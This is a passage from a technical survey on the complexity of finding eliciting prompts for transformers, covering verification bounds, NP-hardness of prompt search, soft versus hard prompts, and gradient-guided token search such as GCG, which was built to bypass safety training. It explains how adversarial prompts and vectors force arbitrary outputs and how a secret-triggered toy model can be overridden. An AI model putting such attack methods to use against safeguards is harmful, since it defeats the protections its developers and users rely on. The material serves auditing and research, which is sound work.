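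Sälzer and colleagues' hardness proofs depend on hardmax and leave open whether the same results hold for the softmax attention of real models. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) partly answers this by proving that the problem is undecidable for softmax transformers with just two attention layers, even without information about positions. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the problem is also undecidable in general for state space models, which process a text by updating a running summary instead of using attention.

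### What incomplete verifiers can certify

A verifier can avoid much of this difficulty if it is allowed to return "don't know". Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. When it certifies that no bad input exists, the certificate is correct, but it fails to certify some safe networks. The certificate covers every allowed input, unlike a statistical estimate from random trials.

These verifiers usually calculate a range that is sure to contain all possible outputs. Suppose a network takes an input p between 0 and 1, computes p and 1 − p, and adds them. The sum is always 1, but a verifier that tracks only ranges puts each term between 0 and 1, and therefore the sum between 0 and 2. If any output above 1.5 is bad, the verifier raises a false alarm. A more precise verifier describes each term as a linear function of p, so p cancels out and the sum is exactly 1.

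Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If q and k lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k. For q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product is 0.18, so the first bound, 0.2, is close and the second, 0.9, is far too high. For other inputs, the second bound is better. An earlier method always used the first. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tune a mixture of the two bounds for each product. On six-layer models, this let them certify changes up to about 3.6 times as large.

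Liu and colleagues tested encoders with up to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same when the embedding of one word moves by less than a small distance and the rest of the review stays fixed. This covers any replacement word whose embedding is close enough, but there may be no such word.

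The size of the permitted change makes a large difference. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, tested small attention models on images of handwritten digits. They improved on CROWN, a standard method that uses linear bounds, by calculating the exact worst case of the softmax step, given a separate range for each attention score. The worst case always puts every score at one end of its range. With 16 scores there are 65,536 such combinations, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that it is enough to check 17 of them. For a model that distinguishes zeros from ones, the verifiers certified these shares of the correctly classified images:

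| Largest change to each pixel | CROWN | With the exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |

With all ten digits, the improved verifier certified only 12.9% of images at 0.02 and 1.2% at 0.03. An uncertified image may still be safe if the bounds are too loose to prove it.

The 2026 competition included a benchmark with a network of 138 million parameters, but it was an image classifier without attention, and some of its questions concerned changes to a single pixel. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark had at most 76,000 parameters. Other benchmarks included larger networks with vision transformer components, but these took only four or five numbers as input. The sentence benchmark used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, whose input was a 30-number embedding of the sentence computed by a separate language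 model. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variations with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing their embeddings. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. Such a proof does not cover the language model that computes the embeddings, and the embedding of a new paraphrase might fall outside the box.

Work on larger language models has begun. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on verifying large GPT models. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) analyzed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately, bounding how far changes to a head's input vectors can move its output in a chosen direction. His bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from linear methods.

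Ataei also proved that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if their vectors can vary freely within boxes. It is easy if each position instead has a list of permitted tokens. A head's output is a weighted average of values from the positions it attends to. When the token doing the attending is fixed, this average can exceed a number t only if the sum of unnormalized weight × (value − t) over all positions can exceed zero. Each term in the sum depends only on the token at its own position, so an algorithm can maximize the terms separately. With ten positions and 50,000 options for each, this takes 500,000 evaluations for each t, although there are about $10^{47}$ combinations. This method does not work for the whole model, because in later layers the vector at each position also depends on the tokens at other positions.

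## How hard is it to find the best prompt in the worst case?

Yu and colleagues' NP-completeness theorem is about deciding whether a single prompt, placed before every question in a list, can bring a transformer's average loss on the answers down to a threshold α. The input consists of the transformer, the questions and their answers, α, and two numbers c and d that limit the prompt's length. The prompt can have at most c·L^d tokens, where L is the length of the longest answer. With c = 10 and d = 1, for instance, answers of up to 50 tokens allow prompts of up to 500.

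The problem is in NP because the prompt's length is limited, so the prompt can serve as a proof that is quick to check. For each pair, the checker feeds the model the prompt, the question and the correct answer, reads off the probability of each answer token given the text before it, and adds up the negative logarithms. It doesn't need to sample any outputs.

### A prompt as a truth assignment

For the other half of the proof, Yu and colleagues translate a 3-SAT formula with N variables and M clauses into a transformer and one question-answer pair. The vocabulary has a token for each variable, one for each clause, and a symbol that ends the output. Repeating a variable's token in the prompt makes that variable true, and leaving it out makes it false. The order of the tokens doesn't matter, because the attention layer computes only each token's share of the text.

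The question is the token for the first clause, and the correct answer lists the other clause tokens in order and then stops. After the token for clause 7, the network scores clause 7 from the shares of its three variables, much as the earlier ReLU networks scored clauses from zeros and ones. A share above 1/N counts as true and a share near zero as false. If the clause holds, the token for clause 8 gets nearly all the probability. If it fails, at least N + 1 other tokens are as probable as the token for clause 8. The threshold α is ln 2, so the whole answer needs a probability of at least one half, and a single failed clause brings it below that.

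Any prompt that works therefore gives a satisfying assignment. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a prompt that works, except perhaps the all-true and all-false assignments, which are easy to check directly. The weights as printed need a small correction, because the term that picks out the current clause is also affected by clause tokens from earlier in the answer. Storing the last token separately from the averages fixes this without changing the argument.

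The translation keeps the problem to a manageable size. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a vocabulary of 500 tokens plus the stop symbol, embeddings of 2,000 numbers, and prompts of at most about 119,000 tokens.

Since the translation uses one question, the problem is NP-complete even for a single question-answer pair. Greedy decoding doesn't make it easier, because a clause that holds also makes the next clause token the most probable one. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, because computing that prompt's loss and comparing it with α would solve the NP-complete problem.

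Yu and colleagues restrict the result about the lowest loss to methods that are guaranteed to find the best prompt overall. Most gradient-based methods only reach a local optimum, a prompt that small changes don't improve. But the construction also covers some weaker guarantees. With 20 clauses, the right prompt has a loss below 0.00001, while every prompt that fails a clause has a loss above 0.69. An algorithm that always came within 0.5 of the lowest loss would therefore also solve 3-SAT. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that usually does well without a guarantee.

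### What changes when the model is fixed

The proof starts with a formula, and the weights and even the vocabulary are constructed from it. An auditor instead starts with trained weights and a target to test them on. Yu and colleagues point out that the theorem extends to any class of transformers that can imitate theirs on the relevant inputs without being much larger, so it isn't specific to one architecture. But such a class can contain hard instances even if no trained model is one of them.

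The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to one model with a fixed context window, the maximum length of text it can process. Only finitely many tasks fit in the window, so in principle a table could list the best prompt for each, and looking one up would take a bounded amount of time. But someone would still have to find those prompts to fill in the table, and that can be hard. For example, Model B, the toy model with the hidden ten-token secret, is a single fixed model, yet someone who doesn't know the secret can't find its prompt.

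A more informative theorem would fix the weights and let the prompts and targets grow. Qiu and colleagues' transformer, which runs any program placed in its prompt, suggests what such a theorem might look like. For that model, the shortest prompt that produces a given string within a time limit is the shortest program that does so. The program's length is the string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, up to details of the programming language. Pass (2026) recounts in *The Value of a Prompt* that he and Yanyi Liu connected the average-case hardness of computing this quantity to the existence of one-way functions. The details of the language matter, so their results don't automatically carry over to this transformer. But the results make it doubtful that fixing the weights makes the search much easier if the model is a general-purpose computer and the prompts can be long.

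Adrian Cosma has proposed a similar quantity for trained models: the length of the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text under deterministic decoding. Pass notes that the known way to compute it is to try every prompt, which takes exponential time.

Typical instances of 3-SAT can be far easier than the worst case. To check chip designs and software, engineers routinely run SAT solvers, programs that look for satisfying assignments, on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. The solvers often finish within minutes. Yet a formula encoding the claim that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, has only 380 variables and can take a standard solver longer than anyone would wait. With the kind of reasoning most solvers use, the number of steps needed to refute such formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes.

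SAT solvers do well on formulas from chip design because those formulas have structure that the solvers can exploit. Prompt search on trained models might be easy for a similar reason, but the success of SAT solvers is no evidence that it is. Also, when no solution exists, a SAT solver that finishes can prove it, while a typical prompt search just runs out of time.

### Knowing which prompt is best

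A searcher with unlimited computing power would still face a statistical problem. They want the prompt that does best on a task in general, but they can only measure prompts on a sample of examples.

Yu and colleagues give a bound on how large the sample must be. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and prompts of up to ten tokens, about 94,000 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every prompt's success rate on the sample is within ten percentage points of its true rate. This number grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and in the worst case the sample does have to grow that fast. For some transformer and some task, there is at least a 90% chance that a random sample of 200 examples has an 80-token prompt that succeeds on all 200 but on less than a tenth of the task as a whole. In the proof, every possible sample has its own prompt, which makes the transformer give the correct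 answers for that sample.

A milder version of this occurs in practice. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports a search that raised reasoning-task accuracy from 0.40 to 0.80 on the examples used to choose the prompt, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 on separate test examples.

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied the statistical problem without the computational one in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* by using models so small that they could try every prompt. The models predict sequences of zeros and ones, and in most of the experiments prompts have at most 15 digits, so there are 65,534 possible prompts. The team trained 1,140 networks and ran more than 250,000 exhaustive searches. Most of these searches were on the ideal predictor, which applies Bayes' rule exactly.

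In one experiment, each training sequence comes from one of two coins, picked at random. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The task is to predict flips of the 70% coin. The best prompt is all heads, even though seven heads in ten flips looks more natural. The prompt only has to indicate which coin produced the flips, and every head is evidence for the 70% coin.

Now suppose that prompts have at most five flips and each example in the sample is a single flip. The best prompt is five heads, after which the ideal predictor gives the next head a probability of 69.9%. The runner-up is four heads, with 69.7%. Exhaustive search picks the right one only if at least 69.79% of the flips in the sample happen to be heads. The formula that Wenliang and colleagues derive for this case gives the following chances:

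| Flips in the sample | Chance that exhaustive search picks the best prompt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 68% |

More data can make the search less reliable, and after 10,000 flips it still picks the wrong prompt about a third of the time. This mistake barely affects predictions, because the two prompts lead to nearly the same ones, but it undermines any explanation of why the winning prompt won.

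Results were worse for a 60% coin, which never appeared in training. When prompts could have up to 10 or 15 flips and each example had 100 flips, the searches failed to identify the best prompt for any type of predictor, including the ideal one. The best length also jumps as the limit rises. For predicting only the next flip, the best prompt has three flips if the limit is anywhere from three to nine, but ten flips if the limit is ten, so someone who stopped at nine would wrongly conclude that short prompts are better.

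Wenliang and colleagues judge the prompt found for a network by comparing it with the ideal predictor's best prompt. A trained network deviates slightly from the ideal and may have a different best prompt, so some prompts that look wrong may be right for the network. This difference can't explain the failures on the ideal predictor. The searches did well in other settings. When the training coins could have any bias with equal probability, the best prompt stood out more clearly, and searches with larger samples usually found it.

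Another experiment used a game with two slot machines. The networks learned from records of players with different levels of skill, and a prompt was a record of eight plays, which indicates how good a player to imitate. Four of the 65,536 possible prompts tied for best. Even with 100,000 simulated games to estimate each prompt's average winnings, exhaustive search ended on one of those four only about 80% of the time. The best prompts showed a player who mostly sticks with the machine that pays, and they led to higher winnings than records of expert play. People often prompt language models with expert examples, and this result suggests that those may not be the best prompts, although the game is far simpler than language.

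Nobody can try every prompt on a real language model. Wenliang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a large set of candidate prompts for positive or negative film reviews, then looked for the best candidate on two smaller models, GPT-2 and Gemma-3. They rarely identified it with a sample of 250 reviews, and needed about 1,700 for even a 50% chance of doing so. Published prompt searches typically use batches of around 200 examples.

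One could settle for a prompt that is close to the best. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a search that aims to find, at a chosen level of confidence, a prompt within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can assemble from a set of building blocks. These blocks are short strings that measurably improve performance when added to existing prompts. The search does not cover a change of tone, for example.

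How much this matters depends on the goal. If an auditor wants any prompt that produces one exact output under greedy decoding, a single run shows whether a prompt works, so there is nothing to estimate. Near-ties then help the auditor, because any of the tied prompts will do.

### Putting a price on the search

None of these results gives the search cost for a particular model and target. Pass proposes a measure that looks as if it might. A prompt is worth b bits for a given output if reproducing that output without the prompt typically costs $2^b$ times as many tokens as with it. For a model that answers immediately, he approximates this by the ratio of probabilities:

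$$\text{value} = \log_2\frac{P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{output})}$$

If a prompt raises the probability of an output from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-2}$, it is worth 38 bits.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a prompt can help by shortening that reasoning. Pass therefore divides the number of tokens in an attempt by its chance of success. Suppose that without the prompt, the model uses 1,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, or 10,000 tokens per success. With the prompt, it uses 50 tokens and succeeds half the time, or 100 tokens per success. The prompt reduces the tokens per success by a factor of 100, so it is worth about 6.6 bits. Because the reasoning varies from run to run, Pass stops each run's reasoning at the most favorable point and takes the median number of tokens per success over many runs.

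He tried this on 12 school mathematics problems with a small reasoning model, using the first step of a correct solution as the prompt. The step consistently lowered the cost for only six of the problems. For the others, the effect was mixed, negligible or harmful.

This measure compares the effort of producing an output with and without a prompt that someone already has, so it leaves out the effort of finding the prompt. That effort can be much smaller or much larger than the measure would suggest. Pass points out that a single token can be worth hundreds of bits if it sets off a long output, yet anyone can find that token in a vocabulary of 50,000 by trying them all. Conversely, a version of model B could say "yes" 1% of the time without its secret and always with it. The secret would be worth only 6.6 bits, but finding it by blind guessing would take around $10^{47}$ tries.

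A measure from Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, which Pass also discusses, comes closer. They consider tasks where a program can verify an answer, and define the search cost as

$$\min_t \frac{t}{F(t)}$$

where F(t) is the probability that the search finds a correct answer within t steps. Finding an eliciting prompt is such a task, because running the model verifies the answer. For blind guessing, the formula gives the cost of one test divided by the solution density, in line with the $1/p$ rule. For other methods, it also shows when to give up and start again. If a search succeeds 10% of the time within one hour and 12% within ten hours, the ratios are 10 hours and 83 hours, so restarting every hour is much better. A known restart schedule comes within a logarithmic factor of the lowest cost without any knowledge of F.

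F is hard to estimate. Pass decided against basing his own measure on this quantity because it can depend on extremely rare successes, which may take exponentially many runs to measure. On model B, no feasible number of runs would produce a success.

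## Does a solution in embedding space imply a solution in tokens?

A transformer computes only on embeddings, so it would accept any other list of vectors in their place. A user who types text can supply only the vectors that belong to tokens, which in the smallest version of GPT-2 are 50,257 points in a 768-dimensional space. A soft prompt can use any vectors in that space. This makes it much easier to search for, because gradient descent can adjust the vectors in small steps to lower the loss.

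Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt, because the embeddings of its tokens are vectors. So if a ten-token prompt elicits a behavior, a soft prompt of ten vectors does too. But a soft prompt that works may not round to a hard prompt that works, and there may be no such hard prompt. For example, suppose a toy model has three tokens, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 2 and 5. It reads two tokens and answers "yes" if their embeddings add up to something between 4.5 and 5.5. Gradient descent might find the soft prompt (2.5, 2.5). Rounding each number to the nearest embedding gives (2, 2), which adds up to 4, so the model answers "no", even though the hard prompt (0, 5) works. If the token with embedding 5 is removed, no hard prompt works, but the soft prompt still does. The value 1/2 for p was the same kind of false solution to the contradictory formula.

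### Every output vector has an input

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied which building blocks of modern networks are surjective as functions from vectors to vectors. Some blocks are surjective only "almost always", which means that for all weights outside a set of zero volume, the unreachable outputs also have zero volume.

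| Building block | Surjective? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network with ReLU or GELU | Not in general |
| Softmax attention | Not in general |
| Either of these with pre-layer normalization | Yes |
| Retention, a simple form of linear attention | Almost always |

A plain ReLU network can be unable to produce some outputs because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If all the weights that feed one output are positive, that output can't fall below a fixed value. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average, and for some model weights a vector with a very large norm gets almost no share of the average, so attention can't produce some large-norm outputs.

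Transformers like GPT-2 avoid both problems by using pre-layer normalization. Each block rescales its input x to a bounded length, applies a function f such as attention, and adds the original x back:

$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

LN(x) stays bounded however long x is. If f is also continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M. In one dimension, g(x) is therefore x plus a term between −M and M. For any target y, g(x) is below y when x is more than M below y, and above y when x is more than M above y. Since g is also continuous, it must equal y somewhere in between.

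In higher dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous function that maps a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. For a target y, Jiang and Haghtalab define

$$F(x)=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

F(x) is always within distance M of y, so F maps a large enough ball around the origin into itself. Brouwer's theorem then gives a point x* with x* = y − f(LN(x*)). Moving the last term to the other side gives g(x*) = y, so x* is an input that produces y.

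The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors, and a stack of surjective layers is surjective. So for any list of final vectors, one per position, some list of input vectors produces it. The argument for retention is different: its output grows roughly with the cube of the input and changes sign when the input does, so it reaches every value, much as $x^3 + x$ reaches every number.

The theorem for transformers holds regardless of training. A transformer whose weights are all zero passes its input through unchanged, so it is surjective too. In any transformer of this type, all the layers together can move the vector at a given position by at most some fixed distance C. If the target vector is much longer than C, the input that produces it is nearly the same vector, so the input already contains the answer.

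Suppose the twin of model B, the toy model that checks the prompt for a secret, is a transformer of this type. Almost certainly no hard prompt matches the secret, so none makes the model output "yes". But a soft prompt can put a long vector that stands for "yes" directly into the last position. The failed check shifts the result by only a bounded amount, so the model still outputs "yes".

Some tokens may be impossible to elicit even if the final vector can be chosen freely. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector and that token's own vector. If one token's vector lies halfway between those of two others, its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the single highest-scoring token, which is the one greedy decoding picks. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore claim control only over tokens whose vectors extend further than all the others in some direction.

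### Why the proof stops at vectors

Jiang and Haghtalab present their result as evidence that safety training alone cannot protect a model, but they acknowledge that it does not directly apply to attacks through text prompts. The proof shows that x* exists somewhere in the embedding space, but not that it matches any token's embedding.

Hard prompts must miss almost every output vector, because all finite prompts can be put in a list and no list can contain every point of a continuous space. But to produce the desired token, the final vector only has to fall somewhere in the region where the decoding rule selects that token, and such a region usually has some volume. Whether any hard prompt leads into that region depends on the particular weights and embeddings, which are not part of the topological argument.

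The theorem also allows any input at every position where the model produces output. In ordinary use, someone chooses only the prompt, and each later position receives the embedding of the token the model just generated. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in a simplified version of this loop, where the model's final vector is used directly as the next input. The layers can move that vector by at most C, so the second output vector is always within C of the first, and any pair farther apart is unreachable. Real models feed back a token's embedding instead, so this result doesn't show that any particular text is unreachable.

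An experiment with GPT-2 illustrates how permissive the theorem's conditions are. The targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of random words, up to 50 words long. For each output token, the search ran 200 steps of gradient descent to find an input vector, kept that vector, and moved to the next position. It succeeded on all 45 targets, taking about ten seconds per token.

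Each output token had its own input vector, so this is closer to dictating the text than to prompting for it. The result is still useful in copyright disputes. GPT-2 produced sentences written after OpenAI trained it, so a model's ability to output a text, given unusual enough inputs, does not prove that the text was in its training data.

### Bits of control

Dictation becomes harder when there are fewer free vectors than output tokens. In early work on small models (33 million to 2.8 billion parameters), Fort (2023), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text one can dictate this way. He started with a text of random tokens and used gradient descent to find vectors that, when added to the embeddings of the first few tokens, made greedy decoding continue with a random target. In Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, changing the vector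 at a single position was enough to dictate about 24 tokens with a 50% success rate. In a model from the same family with 1.4 billion parameters, it was enough for about 128.

A vector in Pythia-70m has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total, so there are $2^{8192}$ possible vectors. (Fort's paper gives the figure as $2^{2048}$, which doesn't match its own inputs.) Choosing one of about 50,000 tokens takes only $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. One vector therefore has about 525 times the capacity of one token, and by the counting argument it could never reliably determine more than about 525 random tokens.

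Fort defines a model's attack resistance as the number of input bits that an attacker must control to determine one bit of output:

$$\chi=\frac{\text{input bits controlled}}{\text{output bits determined}}$$

For comparison, he also searched for hard prompts. The search went through the first positions of a 40-token text, trying every token in the vocabulary at each one and keeping whichever made the target most probable. Controlling one output token needed about eight input tokens this way, but only about 1/24 of one position's vector (21 of its 512 numbers) when he searched over vectors.

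| Pythia-70m | One input token | One input vector |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 16 bits | 8,192 bits |
| Output tokens controlled | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Attack resistance χ | 8.3 | 21.7 |

A vector controlled about 200 times as much text as a token. Most of that advantage comes from the vector's larger capacity, because each bit of a token was about 2.6 times as effective as each bit of a vector. Fort finds it natural that tokens are more effective per bit, since the model was trained on tokens and not on arbitrary vectors.

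He takes the similar resistances as support for the dimension hypothesis, which holds that models are easy to manipulate when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. A standard image classifier, for example, takes in 150,528 numbers and returns one of 1,000 labels. The hypothesis predicts that the amount of text an attacker can dictate is proportional to how many numbers the attacker controls and inversely proportional to how many different texts the same change has to work on. Twelve experiments on the 1.4-billion-parameter model fit this prediction well. For instance, controlling half the numbers in a vector had about the same effect as controlling all of them with a change that had to work on two texts.

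The resistance is less constant than Fort suggests. It ranges from 15 to 25 across the Pythia models, but it is 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1, whose vectors have as many dimensions as those of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. The calculation also assumes that all 16 bits of each number matter, which Fort doubts. If only about six bits mattered, the resistance would be the same for vectors as for tokens. The figure of eight input tokens partly reflects the search method, which passed over each position only once. A counting argument gives a minimum of only about one input token per output token for random targets, so a better search might need fewer than eight.

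### From soft prompts to hard prompts

An obvious way to turn a soft prompt into a hard one is to replace each vector with the nearest token embedding. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, report that this strongly degrades a well-trained soft prompt, citing experiments by Khashabi and colleagues. One likely reason is that trained soft prompts tend to lie away from the vocabulary's embeddings, so even the nearest one can be far off. Hard-prompt searches therefore often use gradients to choose among tokens throughout, instead of rounding once at the end.

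Soft prompts can also depend on details of the model used in the search. Wen and colleagues optimized prompts of eight positions to match a given image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They then gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses the same text encoder. For images from one large web collection, the similarity between the original and generated images was 0.41 with soft prompts and 0.70 with hard prompts from their own method, even though the search for soft prompts had fewer restrictions.

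In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) compared soft and hard prompts on a more demanding task. They specified a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then searched for five-position prompts that brought a model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to that target. Soft prompts generally came closer. In prompts that mixed vectors and tokens, the error fell as the share of vectors grew.

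But some targets were also hard to reach with soft prompts, particularly those of medium entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, from zero if one token has all of it to a maximum if every token has the same share. The same was true in untrained networks, so training is not the cause. Wang and colleagues suspect the transformer architecture or the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities, but leave the question open. Some limit is unavoidable because the final vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, 768 numbers determine 50,257 probabilities, so even a network that can reach every final vector can't reach every distribution.

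Both soft and hard prompts matched targets more easily when the language model itself had produced those targets in response to random tokens. A perfect hard prompt exists for each such target, because the random tokens that produced it are one. Soft prompts also matched probabilities from a different language model more easily than artificial ones. Arbitrary targets may therefore exaggerate how often hard prompts fail to produce the outputs that people care about.

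Hard prompts are also more flexible than readable text would suggest. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 answers to each of 100 ordinary instructions from the chat model Vicuna-7B. They then searched for other token sequences that made those answers as probable as possible. The search started from GPT-4's guess at the instruction and usually ended in partial gibberish. In 92% of cases, the resulting prompt reproduced the original instruction's effect on the model better than GPT-4's guesses did.

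For a request to describe how stars form, GPT-4 guessed a fluent question about what leads to new stars. Answers to the original request were about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question than after the original, but only about 80 times less probable after the gibberish. These factors are geometric means for whole answers, so the difference per token is much smaller.

The strange tokens affect the output. Replacing a single token with a marker for "unknown" generally changed the output more in the gibberish than in the original instructions. A penalty for unnatural text made the prompts more readable but worse at imitating the originals. The gibberish also worked on other models. When Melamed and colleagues tried the prompts from Vicuna on Google's Gemini Pro, GPT-4 gave 75 of the 100 responses the top rating for answering the original instruction. Soft prompts can't be tested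 this way because Gemini Pro doesn't accept vectors from users.

This is good evidence that when one hard prompt elicits a behavior, others that nobody would think to write often do too. It is weaker evidence about soft prompts, because every target in the experiment came from a hard prompt.

### Soft-prompt length as a distance

The number of vectors in a soft prompt might indicate how readily a model shows a behavior. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, defines the conditional distance to a behavior as the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss on a task down to a chosen threshold. If there is no natural threshold, he looks for the point of saturation, where another vector no longer brings a meaningful improvement. His results for Pythia-70m show how much tasks can differ:

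| Vectors in the soft prompt | Loss when repeating one token | Loss when predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 512 | not tested | 0.994 |
| 1,024 | not tested | 0.995 |

Four vectors were enough to make the model repeat a token almost perfectly. Its chess kept improving up to about 512 vectors, but even then it struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the model can't really play chess and only has mechanisms that help with things like the format of the moves.

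A long soft prompt can also teach the model something new. Nordby prefers soft prompts to methods that change the weights, because changed weights might add abilities that the original model lacked. But for chess, a separate small network produced each vector from the players' ratings. With 512 vectors, these networks have over 33 million parameters in total, which were trained on about 28 million tokens of chess games. Some of the improvement may come from information about chess that the prompt gained in training. A short soft prompt can hold less information, so its success is stronger evidence that the model already had the ability.

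Nordby also used soft prompts to partly undo fine-tuning. The chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, was slightly worse than the original at predicting web text, with a loss 0.025 higher. When each version had its own soft prompt of 64 vectors, the difference shrank to 0.009, but the chat version still produced more dialogue than the original.

The measured distances depend on how well the optimization works, and Nordby ran most of his experiments on a single consumer graphics card without reaching convergence. On a grid pathfinding task, the largest model had a loss of 0.54 with 16 vectors and 0.59 with 64, although adding vectors should not raise the loss. With more computation, some behaviors might be closer than they look. A distance in vectors also does not translate into a number of tokens. Fort's factor of about 200 comes from dictating random text to one small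 model.

### Reading a soft-prompt result

A successful soft prompt shows that some vectors elicit the behavior, but leaves open whether any text does. The evidence that text can do so is weakest when the soft prompt is large enough to contain the answer, as in the GPT-2 experiment. It is stronger when a few vectors make a model perform well on many inputs that the search never used, because such a small prompt can't store all the answers. The ability then probably comes mostly from the model, so a hard prompt is worth searching for.

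A proof that no soft prompt of ten vectors works would also rule out every ten-token hard prompt. A failed search doesn't prove this, because gradient descent can get stuck, and Wang and colleagues found that different starting points could lead to very different results. Ataei's result on single attention heads also shows that working with vectors doesn't always make the exact problem easier.

Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts. Model B is a counterexample to the strongest reading of this claim, since a soft prompt may make it output "yes" without revealing the secret. If the secret unlocked a complicated skill instead of a single word, a soft prompt might fail to elicit that skill.

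An attacker can use a soft prompt only if they can supply vectors to the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can do so, but they can also retrain the model, so soft prompts add little to what they could already do. Users of a text-only service can't supply vectors.

Images fall between tokens and freely chosen embeddings. As Fort points out, some models convert images into vectors and insert them among the text embeddings, and some retrieval systems do the same with documents. Someone who sends an image controls its pixels, not the resulting vectors, so the surjectivity theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable image exists. But pixels are nearly continuous, since each color value typically has 256 levels and rounding changes it by at most about 0.2% of its range. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 1.2 million bits, as much as about 77,000 tokens.

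## How does gradient-guided token search work?

Gradient descent can improve a soft prompt in small steps, but tokens are discrete, so it can't gradually change one into another. Gradient-guided token search instead uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps at each step, then runs the model on some of the resulting prompts and keeps the best one. The standard version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They built it to get past safety training, but the algorithm works the same way for any fixed output.

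### A score for near misses

Suppose the target is the sentence "The kettle is on the shelf." Under greedy decoding, a prompt either produces this sentence or doesn't, and almost every prompt doesn't. A search that saw only success or failure would be guessing blindly. GCG therefore minimizes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the target's probability given the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log P(t_1\ldots t_H\mid x)=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log P(t_h\mid x,\,t_1\ldots t_{h-1})$$

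Here x is the prompt and $t_1$ to $t_H$ are the tokens of the target. The searcher knows the whole target, so one run of the model on the prompt followed by the target gives all H probabilities.

For a seven-token target, the loss is about 32 if each token has a probability of 0.01 and about 0.74 if each has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding always produces the target when the loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), and Jones and colleagues found that it often does so at much higher losses.

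### Estimating a swap without trying it

A prompt of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million possible single-token swaps, and testing all of them would take a million runs of the model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, derived a shortcut. Suppose the token at some position has the embedding $e_a$, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. If a token with the embedding $e_b$ replaces it, the loss changes by approximately

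$$\mathcal{L}_b-\mathcal{L}_a\approx g\cdot(e_b-e_a)$$

This first-order estimate multiplies the slope at the current point by the distance moved. One forward pass through the model gives the loss, and one backward pass gives $g$ for every position. A matrix multiplication then gives $g\cdot e_b$ for every token in the vocabulary, so all million estimates take little more compute than the two passes.

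The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from $e_a$ to $e_b$. This is nearly true for a tiny step, but the main part of the error grows with the square of the distance. A token swap covers the whole distance at once, and the slope may flatten or reverse on the way.

A softened version of the three-token model from the last section shows what can go wrong. The tokens have embeddings 0, 2 and 5, and the model takes two of them as input. It now outputs "yes" with probability $e^{-(s-5)^2}$, where s is the sum of the two embeddings, so the loss for the target "yes" is $(s-5)^2$. If the current prompt is (2, 0), the sum is 2, the loss is 9, and the slope at both positions is 2(s − 5) = −6.

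| New prompt | Distance moved | Estimated change in loss | Actual change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | +5 | −30 | −5 | 4 |
| (5, 0) | +3 | −18 | −9 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | +2 | −12 | −8 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | −2 | +12 | +16 | 25 |

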